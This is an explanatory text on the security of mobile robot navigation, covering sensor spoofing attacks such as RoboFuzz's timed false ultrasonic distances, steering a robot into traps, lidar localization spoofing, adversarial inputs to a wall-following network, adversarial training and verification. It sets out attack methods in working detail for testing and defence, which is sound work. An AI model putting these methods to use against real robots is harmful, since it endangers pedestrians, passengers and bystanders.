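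In *How to Secure Autonomous Mobile Robots?*, Wang, Tok and colleagues tried to cause such collisions with a real cleaning robot, an iRobot Create 2 with one ultrasonic sensor at the front. They used fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many unusual inputs. Radamsa, an ordinary fuzzing tool, produced 1,006 distances that jumped wildly, and the robot's control program rejected them as faulty. Wang and colleagues therefore built RoboFuzz, which produces false distances that could occur in ordinary driving.

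RoboFuzz monitors the true readings until the robot is close to a wall, for instance under 20 cm away. It then replaces them with steadily rising distances, as if the obstacle were a pet walking away, so the robot keeps driving. Wang and colleagues counted a crash when the robot came within 5 cm of an obstacle. RoboFuzz succeeded in all 30 trials, compared with 5 for dangerous values sent at random moments and none for Radamsa. Timing made most of the difference, because a falsely long reading has no effect when there is no obstacle nearby.

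These trials are strong evidence about the control program but weaker evidence about an attacker who has no access to the software. Wang and colleagues read and replaced the distances over Wi-Fi, whereas an outside attacker would have to estimate the true distance remotely and suppress the true echo. The robot moved at 5 cm/s, so it took about three seconds to cover the last 15 cm. At 0.5 m/s it would take 0.3 seconds, so the attacker would have to sustain the false readings for less time, and a monitoring program would have less time to react.

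### A needless stop

An attacker can often stop a robot with one falsely short distance reading, or two if the robot uses a median filter. How long it stays stopped depends on its restart rule. A robot that waits for a person to restart it may stand still for an hour. If it instead resumes at the next clear reading, it loses only a fraction of a second, and the attacker has to keep repeating the error to hold it in place.

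RoboFuzz could also cause these stops. Wang and colleagues placed the cleaning robot in one of two rooms joined by an automatic sliding door. When the door opened, the measured distance ahead should have increased sharply, but RoboFuzz supplied steadily falling distances, as if the door were a wall. This kept the robot out of the second room in 28 trials out of 30, compared with 3 for random alterations.

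Planners in self-driving cars are harder to stop this way. According to Zhang and colleagues, a false object has to persist over several frames and appear close enough to demand an immediate response. Adding convincing lidar points less than 5 m from a modern sensor is difficult. As a possible alternative, they describe a false car farther away that appears to move towards the victim's path, so that the software predicts a conflict and brakes early. Object tracking can also help the attacker, because a tracker that has accepted a false object may keep it through frames in which the attack fails.

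A slow robot would ignore most objects 5 m away. But false ultrasonic echoes can appear at any distance down to the edge of the sensor's blind zone, so a delivery robot with ultrasound may be easier for an attacker to stop than a car with lidar.

A learned controller may also stop because its readings are unlike anything in its training. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) tested this in a simulated 10 by 10 m maze. The controllers learned by trial and reward to reach a goal, using 20 lidar distances across the front half of the robot plus the exact distance and direction of the goal. The researchers then added a square zone in which random noise of up to 5 m disturbed every lidar distance.

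They trained controllers with two common algorithms, TD3 and PPO. Without noise, the TD3 controller reached the goal in 87.2% of runs and the PPO controller in 83.0%. With a noisy square of 7 by 7 m, the rates fell to 51.4% and 35.2%. Plots of 100 runs by the PPO controller show how it failed:

| PPO controller's training | Test | Reached goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | 79 | 21 | 0 |
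| No noise | 7 × 7 m noise | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| 3 × 3 m noise | No noise | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| 3 × 3 m noise | 7 × 7 m noise | 49 | 51 | 0 |

For the controller trained without noise, crashes hardly increased, but in half of the runs the robot idled until time ran out. Training with noise nearly doubled its successes in the noisy maze but more than doubled its crashes, because the robot now kept driving through bad readings. Wisniewski and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which deducted one point for either a crash or a timeout, so a controller lost nothing by risking a crash instead of idling. Someone who looked only at the success rate would choose the more dangerous robot for a building full of people. For the TD3 controller, training with noise did not even improve the success rate.

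The noise in this benchmark was random, so an attacker who chose the errors could probably do more harm.

An idling robot in a corridor is mostly a nuisance, because it moves slowly, people can walk around it, and nobody relies on it to keep going. It can still block a fire door or delay a medicine delivery. Xu, Han and colleagues note that indoor robots tend to be slower than outdoor ones and so suffer less damage in a crash.

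If a robot stops while crossing a road, it stays in the path of traffic. Crossing 7 m of road at 0.5 m/s takes 14 seconds, during which the sensor takes 126 readings, and one false reading may be enough to stop the robot. Stopping is also dangerous when another vehicle is following. Even if both brake equally hard, the one behind continues at full speed until its driver reacts, so it will hit the one in front if the gap is short. Xu, Han and colleagues say a rear-end collision is likely when a false lidar obstacle makes a car brake on a motorway.

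Two recent incidents, neither of them an attack, show both kinds of danger. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes a car that became stranded on a rail crossing in November 2026 and reversed through the lowered gate to get off. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* describes a robot that crossed on a red light in Tallinn in October 2026 and was hit by a bus that had braked sharply. Standing passengers fell, and the transport company said up to nine people were injured. The robot's operator blamed a misread traffic signal. Because the people hurt were on the bus, a risk assessment that covers only what the robot might hit would have missed them.

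### A detour chosen by the attacker

An attacker can also use obstacle avoidance to control where a robot goes. If an object appears on its left, the robot moves right, so an attacker who keeps making objects appear can steer it a long way. *Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack of this kind in which another robot poses as an obstacle. The attacking robot needs no access to the victim's software and no knowledge of its sensors.

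The attacking robot first approaches from several directions and notes when the victim changes course, to learn how far and how wide the victim detects obstacles. After each disturbance the victim heads straight for its goal again, so its paths cross near the goal. The attacker then collects many examples of its own position and the victim's response, and fits a model that predicts the next response. Finally, it tests positions in the model and moves to the one that should bring the victim closest to a chosen trap, such as a pothole or an area without radio contact.

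In simulation, the victim reached one trap after travelling 5.52 m in 89 steps, and a more distant one after 18.35 m in 296 steps. At 0.5 m/s, those trips would take about 11 and 37 seconds. The attack therefore has to last much longer than the one that causes a collision, although each push can be gentle. A cruder version, in which the attacker kept crowding the victim from one side, could not keep control because its prediction errors added up.

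Li and colleagues also designed a version that would look less suspicious to an observer, in which the attacker stands still whenever the victim is already moving in the direction the attacker wants. The victim in that test used a different steering method and reached the trap after 169 steps and 6.56 m.

Planners and rules that steer a robot towards a goal while avoiding obstacles are exposed to these attacks. Li and colleagues tested two common types. One simulates several movements and picks the best, and the other treats the goal as a pull and obstacles as a push. The pull of the goal limits where an attacker can set a trap for a car-like robot. The attacker has to stay on the same side of the robot's heading as the goal, with the trap on the other side. If the attacker and the goal are on opposite sides, the robot turns back towards its goal and the attack may fail.

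The simulations favor the attacker, who is faster than the victim and measures its movements without error. The victim also doesn't check for an obstacle that keeps returning. Such a check would be a natural way to interrupt the attack. For example, the victim could stop and call an operator after several unexplained detours.

False readings could in principle replace the attacking robot, but each false object would have to appear at the right distance and in the right direction for many seconds while the victim moves. Lou and colleagues tested nothing this demanding in their work on false ultrasonic echoes. A real object, which produces true readings, is easier to control.

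### A wrong turn

An attacker needs much less preparation to make a wall follower turn the wrong way, because the robot uses every reading to steer. Under the patrol robot's 30 cm rule, a distance reading that is too long on the left turns the robot towards the wall, but the next true reading shows that the wall is too close, and the robot turns back.

The danger grows quickly if the error continues. Take a robot moving at 0.5 m/s with 30 cm between its side and the wall, and suppose a false reading makes it turn left at 30 degrees a second. After time *t* its sideways movement is

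(v/ω) × (1 − cos ωt)

where *v* is its speed and ω its turning rate in radians per second. Seven false readings in a row, or 0.8 seconds, move it about 8 cm towards the wall. Fourteen move it the full 30 cm. The second seven do nearly three times as much damage as the first seven, because the robot is by then pointing at the wall. Its front corner would in fact touch sooner.

A network's occasional wrong commands can be harmless because the next decision tends to correct scattered errors, but an attacker can make the errors persist in one direction.

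When a network steers the robot, any of the 24 readings may contribute to a wrong turn, including some from behind the robot, and the combination that changes the decision may vary from moment to moment. Whether a rule or a network is steering, a true reading from the side the robot is turning towards can interrupt the wrong turn. A protective stop with its own sensor can also interrupt it, unless the attack reaches that sensor too.

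A falsely short distance reading on the left makes a wall-following robot steer away from the wall instead. The robot may lose the wall and end up in the middle of the room, where the distances around it differ from those in its training data.

### Drift from a false position

A robot with a map can take a wrong route even when all of its decisions are correct for its estimated position. If that estimate shifts 50 cm to the left, the planner compensates by steering the robot 50 cm to the right, which takes it off its path.

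*SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports experiments with real ground vehicles in which false lidar points shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 m for all three localization programs tested. Nagata and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which much smaller errors were enough to take a car out of its lane, 29 cm on an ordinary road and 74 cm on a motorway.

The error has to build up over several scans. A false wall that stays at the same distance changes little from one scan to the next, so it tends to have little effect on the matching program's estimate. If the wall jumps too far, it fails the test for matching points and the program discards it. The attack does damage when the wall moves by an amount between these extremes. In the simplified case described earlier, where the estimate drifts by 20 cm a second, a cart with 70 cm of clearance on each side would be steering into a wall after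 3.5 seconds.

Obstacle avoidance can keep a cart from hitting a wall when its position estimate is wrong. For a similar attack on camera-based localization, Zhang and colleagues link position error to collision only for robots without obstacle avoidance. A cart that can still measure its true distance to the wall will stop or steer away, although it may then be lost. This protection doesn't cover hazards the robot knows only from its map. Many horizontal range sensors cannot detect a downward staircase, so the map marks it as forbidden, and a position error of 3 m moves the forbidden area 3 m away from the stairs.

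The position error can also affect other decisions. Zhang and colleagues shifted a car's estimated position by less than a metre in recorded driving data. In one case the software then predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car, which could trigger needless braking.

Motion sensors can interrupt the drift because false light does not affect them. Nagata and colleagues propose a defence that discards the lidar position if the direction and speed it implies differ too much from those given by wheel or inertial sensors. The robot then uses the motion sensors alone until the attack ends, when the defence restarts the lidar program. The defence detected the errors with more than 90% accuracy. But estimates from motion sensors also drift, so the robot can't rely on them indefinitely.

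### How much filters and extra sensors absorb

Developers often object that ordinary filters and spare sensors will defeat attacks like these. Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (*A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*) got this reply when they reported attacks to the developers of three open-source control programs for drones and other vehicles. The researchers had some reason to take it seriously, having failed to reproduce 6 of 12 known attacks.

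They then used simulations to find the conditions each attack needs, which averaged 4.4 per attack, many of them missing from the original papers. When these conditions were met and the attacks were tuned, 11 of the 12 worked. They also checked 30,059 logs from real users and found that, on average, 57.08% of the vehicle configurations met the conditions for an attack.

That result undermines the claim that filters and spare sensors make attacks impractical, but it doesn't apply directly to range sensors. The 12 attacks targeted satellite positioning, motion sensors, magnetic sensors, data connections and a downward camera. Half of them were worst-case versions, in which the attacker overcomes limits that constrained real experiments, for instance by disturbing every motion sensor at once.

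Kim and colleagues describe an example in which a vehicle runs three estimators side by side, and its software switches to another if the current one performs worst. Each estimator has its own gyroscope, but all three share a single rangefinder, so switching does not correct a false distance reading.

Combining different kinds of sensor is a stronger defence. A camera may still detect an object that an attacker has removed from a lidar scan, and Zhang and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle for attacks on one sensor. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in their survey, researchers had tested only 4 against combined sensors, too few to tell how many of the other 55 would fail. Combining sensors can also create a new weakness. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second, a program that merges lidar and camera data missed a vehicle 10 m ahead.

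The SCITOS wall follower would gain little from combining its sensors, because they all use ultrasound. In Li and colleagues' attack, no combination of sensors would reject the attacking robot as a false reading, because every sensor would correctly detect it.

The cleaning robot's control program rejected erratic distances in every trial but accepted RoboFuzz's plausible ones in nearly all of them. Such a filter blocks crude attacks, including some jamming that makes readings jump. To catch a plausible error, the robot needs another source of information, such as the record of normal obstacle positions that Wang and colleagues used.

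Their detection program, Shade, combines three checks. Two look for signs of the network attack, such as a reply that takes 200 milliseconds when the sensor needs at most about 12. These two would miss a false echo, because it arrives through the sensor in the normal way. The third compares each distance with the record of obstacles. This check alone detected all ten attacks that altered the readings, taking 0.8 seconds on average. In that time the cleaning robot moves 4 cm, but a robot travelling at 0.5 m/s moves 40 cm, which is all the room it had in the worked example.

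The same check took 27.1 seconds to detect an attack that silenced a sensor that reports only nearby obstacles. This sensor is normally silent until the robot reaches a wall, so the check could not detect the attack before then.

After an alarm, a second program called Remit slows the robot by 10%, tries to reset the sensor and steers by the recorded obstacles. The robot covered only 4.1% less distance than normal and took only 5% longer, but it was moving without a distance sensor it could trust. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail in a new place or after someone moves the furniture. The record also doesn't include a person standing in the robot's way. If the robot were heavier or faster, stopping would usually be the safer response indoors.

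## Testing a navigation network with adversarial readings

RoboFuzz found dangerous false distances by driving a real robot towards walls. A tester can do part of that work without a robot, using a copy of the network and recorded readings. The tester changes each set of readings slightly, runs the network on it and checks whether the command changes. Ibn Khedher and Rezzoug obtained the 5% figure for the wall-following network from a test of this kind.

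### Setting up the test

The tester first chooses which readings to attack. Recordings of ordinary driving are convenient but may contain few near-collisions, so a test for collisions needs extra readings taken in corners and near walls.

The next choice is ε, the largest change allowed in any reading. The distance it represents depends on the units of the readings. The simulated robot in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) steers by 15 lidar readings, each on a scale from 0 (a collision) to 1 (no obstacle detected). An ε of 0.05 is 5% of that scale, but it would be 5 cm for a network that takes distances in metres.

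The tester also has to decide what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has the network's structure and all its weights, while in a black-box test the attacker can only feed in readings and look at the output. An attacker standing in a corridor may not have the weights, but can sometimes build a substitute network and use it to design false readings. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used one network to alter images of handwritten digits and gave them to another, which got 40.9% of them wrong. For a wall follower, anyone can train a similar network on the SCITOS data, which is free to download.

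An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong command, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the one the attacker chose. If the robot is facing a wall, a change from a sharp right turn to a slight one may be harmless, but a change to "forward" may cause a collision. The tester should therefore record which command the network switched to as well as how often it switched.

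### Searching for the worst change

Suppose a network keeps its command as long as a score stays above zero. The score is a weighted sum of 24 readings, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and is currently 1.2. An attacker lowers the readings that have positive weights and raises the others. If each reading moves by 0.05, the score falls by 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 to zero, and the network changes its command. If each reading instead moved up or down by 0.05 at random, the chance of the score reaching zero would be about one in 17 million.

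Goodfellow and colleagues show that an attacker who can change each of *n* inputs by up to ε can move the score by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. Images are especially easy to attack because they have thousands of pixels. By the same reasoning, an attacker can move the score less on a robot with 24 ultrasonic sensors than on one with several hundred lidar beams, if the weights are of similar size.

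A real network is not a single sum, but over a small range of readings it behaves roughly like one. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to design the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here *x* is the set of readings, *y* is the correct command, and *L* is the loss, a number that rises as the network's confidence in *y* falls. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each reading, how quickly the loss rises as that reading rises. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient and moves each reading by the full ε, up if that raises the loss and down if it doesn't. For a single weighted sum, this is the worst possible change within that limit. In a real network, the gradient changes as the readings change, so a single step can miss the worst change.

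The iterated form takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xᵢ₊₁ = Π(xᵢ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, y)))

If a reading has moved more than ε from its original value, the correction Π brings it back to that limit. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) both work this way, though PGD often starts from a random point within the limits. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), for example, uses ten steps of ε/5, just enough to move a reading from one end of its allowed range to the other.

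PGD's extra steps can make an attack much stronger. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), FGSM with an ε of 0.1 cut the reward of a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal by 20.6%, and ten steps of PGD cut it by 35.7%. A tester who uses only FGSM may therefore overestimate how much error a network can withstand.

DeepFool has no ε at all. It looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a single weighted sum f(x) with weights *w*, for which the answer is

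r = −f(x) × w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the example that sum is 24, so every reading again moves by 1.2/24 = 0.05. When the weights are unequal, DeepFool changes the heavily weighted readings most, whereas FGSM changes them all equally.

For a network with several commands, DeepFool treats the borders between commands as straight, steps to the nearest one, recalculates the gradients, and repeats until the command changes. The search can end exactly on a border, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1 + η, with η = 0.02, to cross it. They report how large the changes had to be, which suits this method better than reporting accuracy.

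On a fully connected network for handwritten digits, DeepFool's changes averaged 11% of the input's overall size, compared with 39% for FGSM. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool because it uses the measure of size that DeepFool minimizes, and because FGSM uses one ε for all the images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

None of these methods works on the decision tree that Hammad and colleagues trained on the front and left distances, because the tree's output is constant between thresholds, so there is no gradient to follow. The tester can instead use the thresholds to find the error needed to change the tree's output.

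### All the sensors or only some

In the example above, an attacker who controls all 24 sensors needs to change each reading by only 0.05. An attacker who controls one has to change it by 1.2:

| Sensors the attacker can change | Change needed in each |
|---|---|
| 24 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.20 |

If half the weights are positive, the row for 12 sensors also applies to an attacker who can alter the readings of every sensor in the ring but can only shorten distances, for example with false echoes.

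Physical attacks mostly resemble the lower rows. Tape over one sensor can make an obstacle 20 cm away disappear from its reading, but it doesn't affect the other 23 sensors. The usual test changes every reading a little, so it overestimates how many sensors an attack affects and underestimates how large the error can be. A network could pass this test at an ε of 0.05 and still fail when one sensor is taped over.

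Testers can correct for this with existing software. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences, accepts a mask that restricts an attack to chosen inputs, and its version of FGSM accepts a different ε for each input. A tester could let the front five readings change by metres and keep the rest fixed. Gradients become less reliable over such large changes, but a tester changing a single sensor's reading can do without them by trying every distance up to 5 m in steps of 1 cm. This takes 500 runs per sensor and sample, or about 65 million for all 24 sensors and the whole SCITOS recording, which is practical for a small network.

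Ibn Khedher and Rezzoug ran three attacks, each of which can change all 24 readings at once. They also describe an attack that changes as few inputs as possible, but they did not run it, and they did not test sensors one at a time.

### The wall-following network under attack

Ibn Khedher and Rezzoug started with a trained network of fully connected layers that takes the 24 SCITOS readings and outputs one of the four commands. They used 30% of the recording for evaluation, or about 1,640 samples. Their attacks were white-box and untargeted. They varied the attack strength from 0 to 1 and measured how often the network still gave the recorded command:

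| Attack | Strength (ε) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Below 0.05 | About the same as without an attack |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 78.74% |
| FGSM | 0.6 | 30.72% |
| FGSM | Above 0.7 | About 22% |
| BIM | 0 to 1 | Similar to FGSM |
| DeepFool | 0.01 | 30.05% |
| DeepFool | Above 0.01 | Stays about the same |

At nine decisions a second, 78.74% accuracy means about two wrong commands every second. A controller that always drove forward would match the recording about 40% of the time, which is more often than the attacked network did at an ε of 0.6.

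Accuracy under FGSM never falls to zero, but the 22% of decisions that remain correct are not necessarily safe. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that on some datasets, some inputs still do not fool the network under FGSM, even with a very large ε. A single large step can skip past the readings that would have changed the command.

BIM and FGSM gave similar results, which is a little odd because an iterated attack should usually do more damage than a single step. Ibn Khedher and Rezzoug's printed formula for BIM repeats the full FGSM step without bringing the readings back within ε. If their software had followed it, ten steps could have moved a reading by ten times ε, and BIM should have been much stronger than FGSM. The similar results suggest that the software did enforce the limit, and perhaps that its steps were too large for the iteration to help.

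### Does the network tolerate 5%?

Ibn Khedher and Rezzoug conclude from these results that the network tolerates a perturbation of "about 5% (i.e. eps = 0.5)" without losing its initial accuracy. The 0.5 is almost certainly a misprint for 0.05, because they report elsewhere that accuracy holds below 0.05 and drops quickly between 0.1 and 0.6. They do not give the scale of the inputs, so the 5% cannot be converted to a distance in metres.

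A network's perturbation tolerance is the largest ε at which some stated property still holds. The property here is average accuracy, which is much weaker than every decision staying the same. Average accuracy can stay high even if the network always gets a rare command wrong, such as the slight left turn. It can also stay the same when individual decisions change, because an attack that pushes the network away from its own output can turn a wrong command into the right one, offsetting a right command that went wrong.

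The 5% figure also leaves out DeepFool. The ε in the DeepFool test was probably an overshoot setting, not a limit on the change to each reading as it is for FGSM. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the epsilon parameter limits the change for some attacks, but for DeepFool it sets the overshoot, called η in the original method. Ibn Khedher and Rezzoug do not name their software, though their formulas use much the same notation as the toolbox. If ε were a limit on each reading, a change of 0.01 would have been enough to ruin the network, and the tolerance would be below 1%.

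The flat curve fits this explanation. Raising the overshoot from 0.01 to 1 roughly doubles a change that has already reached the border, so most decisions that flip at the highest setting should already flip at the lowest. A real limit would have produced a gradual decline, as it did for FGSM. It would also be very strange for DeepFool to ruin the network with changes of 0.01 when FGSM had hardly any effect at nearly 0.05. So the DeepFool curve can't be compared with the other two, and it neither supports nor refutes the 5% figure. Ibn Khedher and Rezzoug do not report the average size of DeepFool's changes, which would have helped.

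DeepFool also seems to have worked badly. With no limit on the change, it should flip nearly every decision, so the only correct commands left should be ones the network originally got wrong. Accuracy was still 78.74% under FGSM at an ε of 0.1, so the network must originally have been wrong on at most about 21% of samples. Accuracy under DeepFool was 30.05%, so the attack must have failed to change at least 9% of the decisions. One possible cause is the network's last layer, which turns scores into probabilities. When the network is very confident, the gradients of these probabilities shrink almost to zero and give the attack little information about how to change the input.

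Even without these problems, an attack can show that a network fails but not that it is safe. If FGSM finds no harmful change below 0.05, a better search might still find one. Only a proof can rule that out, and a companion study of the same task attempts one.

The printed conclusion is broader than the results support. On recorded readings, the network's average accuracy stayed roughly the same when two particular attacks changed each of the 24 readings by less than 0.05.

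### Training on adversarial readings

The obvious remedy is to train the network on the readings that fool it. Adversarial training looks for the network weights θ that minimize

(1/n) × Σ max L(yᵢ, f_θ(x̃ᵢ))

where *n* is the number of training samples and the maximum is over all altered readings x̃ᵢ within ε of the true readings xᵢ. In other words, the network learns from the worst version of each sample. Finding the true worst version is slow, so Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to approximate it and gave the normal and altered samples equal weight. On handwritten digits, this lowered the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network did make a mistake, it was still 81.4% confident on average, so low confidence would be a poor warning sign.

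Training with random noise hardly helped networks resist attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues tried two kinds of noise, and error rates under attack were still 86.2% and 90.4%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely produce a difficult training example. Training with noise did not reliably help in Wisniewski and colleagues' navigation tests either.

Ibn Khedher and Rezzoug tried both methods on the wall follower, adding as many altered samples as there were original ones. At an ε of 0.3, adversarial training improved accuracy under FGSM by 30%. For BIM at the same ε, they give the improvement as 20% in one place and 30% in another. They don't specify whether any of these figures are percentage points. Below an ε of 0.1, where the network supposedly tolerates errors anyway, the defences made no difference or lowered the accuracy.

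Random noise had almost no effect against BIM at an ε of 0.3, but it helped against FGSM at an ε of 0.5 or more. Under DeepFool, adversarial training raised accuracy by 8%, while random noise lowered it by 10%. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, which is one metre if the inputs are in metres, or the full input range if they run from 0 to 1. Noise that strong may have obscured the readings, so we can't judge milder noise from these results.

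Accuracy on recorded samples can also miss what adversarial training does to a robot's driving. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, measured this on a real robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. A network takes 541 lidar readings and chooses between staying still and six movements. Instead of a small ε around each sample, the researchers defined whole sets of scans for which the network must never choose "forward". They trained it with a method that calculates an upper limit on the worst error in each set, so they could guarantee the rule. They then ran the robot through seven scenarios, such as driving around a table and along a narrow hallway:

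| The network must not choose "forward" if | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| No rule (standard training) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring beams read at most 20 cm, and the others at most 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| One beam reads at most 20 cm, and the others at most 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| One beam reads at most 20 cm, and the others at most 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

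The standard network drove best, but Lechner and colleagues could make it choose "forward" with a large object 10 cm in front of the robot. The other networks were immune to that attack and drove worse. The two milder rules caused failures only while the robot was moving forward, which suggests that the networks had become unreliable close to the forbidden cases. With only one result per scenario, we can't reliably distinguish 5 out of 7 from 4 out of 7, but the drop from 7 to 0 is clear.

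The guarantee also requires at least one beam to measure the nearby object correctly, though it holds whatever the other beams read, up to the stated distance. If an attacker makes every beam that hits the object report too great a distance, the scan no longer belongs to the forbidden set and the network may drive the robot forward. This kind of training therefore gives no protection against readings that hide an obstacle, the error most likely to cause a collision.

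Lechner and colleagues also trained the robot's camera network, which recognizes hand gestures, on slightly altered images. When the training altered each colour value by at most one step out of 256, the network misread two gestures over the seven scenarios, the same as with standard training. When the limit was two steps, it misread 18. These results come from one robot in 2021, and researchers have kept working on adversarial training. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, for instance, combines it with smoothing, which is based on random noise.

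### Attacks on a network while it drives

In a test on recorded data, a wrong command has no effect on the next sample. Several recent studies instead attack the network while it drives, usually in simulation, and count crashes.

*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) tests adversarial readings on a network that drives simulated cars, with 100 runs per scenario. The FGSM attack raised the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50 on a highway and from 0.01 to 0.69 where traffic merges. One defence filtered the network's inputs to keep only the main patterns in the data, without changing the network itself. On the highway, it lowered the collision rate under attack to 0.26, still almost nine times the rate without an attack.

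An attacker may not need to keep this up for long. In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to choose when to disturb a simulated car turning left across traffic. This network observed the car's inputs and actions but had no access to the weights of the car's own network. In most cases it caused collisions in more than 90% of runs while disturbing about three time steps on average. As with RoboFuzz, timing mattered a great deal. A test that attacks every reading equally does not measure how much an attacker gains by choosing when to attack.

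*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) provides the clearest comparison with random noise, using a real robot. The small wheeled robot drove around an indoor track in segments of 300 steps. With an ε of 0.2 and access to the network's gradients, the attack drove it off the track in all 9 segments, half the time within about 35 steps. Random changes of the same size never did so in 9 segments, so a test with random noise alone would have made the robot look safe.

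The robot steered using camera images and its own speed. The researchers altered the processed data inside the computer rather than the scene in front of the camera, so the experiment shows how fragile a learned controller can be when its inputs are wrong, but not whether someone in the room could produce those inputs.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* has a good procedure for such tests. It uses 21 settings: FGSM and PGD at five values of ε each, and 11 kinds or levels of random noise and missing data. It runs each setting 30 times and tests every method in the same simulated worlds. It reports the worst setting as well as the average, so a dangerous weakness in one setting isn't obscured by good results in the others. Thirty runs are still few for a safety test, because even if all 30 succeed, the true failure rate could be almost 10%.

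## Proving how much error a controller withstands

A proof can rule out harmful changes to a controller's input, which a failed attack can't do. Neural network verification calculates what a network can output for every input within stated limits. If the command is the same for all of those inputs, no attack within the limits can succeed, including one that nobody has thought of.

A successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on a network's perturbation tolerance, and a proof gives a lower bound. If an attack changes the command at an ε of 0.10, the tolerance is below 0.10, and if a proof holds at 0.03, the tolerance is at least 0.03. The 5% figure for the wall-following network comes only from attacks, so it is not a proven lower bound.

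Attacks can miss many of the collisions a controller could cause. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, checked 780 small networks that steer a robot by lidar, each for three kinds of collision. A verifier found that the network could cause the collision in 2,126 of the 2,340 checks, while gradient-based attacks found only 1,421 cases. In 705 (77%) of the 919 checks where the attacks found no collision, the verifier showed that one was possible.

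### Interval propagation on a small network

Take a network with two inputs, the front and left distances. It drives forward as long as this score is above zero:

ReLU(front − left) + 2 × ReLU(left − 0.5) − 0.45

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With a front distance of 1.0 and a left distance of 0.6, the score is 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.45 = 0.15. The question is whether an attacker who can change each reading by up to 0.05 can reduce the score to zero.

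Interval propagation replaces each number with the range it could take and carries the ranges through the network:

| Quantity | Without an attack | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Left | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| ReLU(front − left) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 × ReLU(left − 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Score | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.35 |

The lower bound is −0.05, so the method fails to prove that the robot keeps driving forward. This bound is too pessimistic because reaching it would require the left distance to be 0.65 in the first term and 0.55 in the second, even though both terms use the same reading.

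The exact answer is easy to find here because both ReLUs receive positive numbers over the whole range, which simplifies the score to front + left − 1.45. The score is lowest when both readings are 0.05 too short. It is then 0.95 + 0.55 − 1.45 = +0.05, so the decision holds for every allowed error.

The true tolerance is 0.075, because two errors of that size add up to 0.15. Interval propagation can prove the decision only for ε below 0.0375, and an attacker who changed only the front reading would need an error of 0.15 to change it. Together, that proof and that attack would show only that the tolerance lies between 0.0375 and 0.15.

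If the verifier splits the range of left distances at 0.6 and checks each half separately, the lower bound rises from −0.05 to 0. Splitting the lower half again raises it to +0.025, which completes the proof. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses this kind of repeated splitting to divide a network's possible inputs into safe and unsafe regions.

### Exact and approximate verifiers

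Interval propagation overestimates the range of outputs the network can produce. A successful proof is therefore valid, but the controller may still withstand an error for which the proof fails.

An exact verifier, given enough time, always returns either a proof that the rule holds or a counterexample, which is an input that breaks it. A ReLU network acts as a weighted sum as long as no ReLU switches between passing a number through (on) and replacing it with zero (off). A computer can therefore use standard methods to find the worst case for each combination of on and off ReLUs. But the number of combinations doubles with each added ReLU, so a network with 32 ReLUs has about 4.3 billion combinations.

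Most of these combinations can never occur. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2019) found that only 11 were possible for a lidar-guided network with 32 ReLUs when the robot was in one particular region of a room. Still, the general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every network.

The strongest current tools mix the two approaches. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN came first. It carries formulas through the network instead of plain ranges, so it can account for two terms depending on the same left distance. In the small example, that would give the exact answer at once. Where a ReLU could be either on or off, the tool starts with an approximate bound and splits the problem into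 cases if the bound is too loose.

### Verifying the wall-following network

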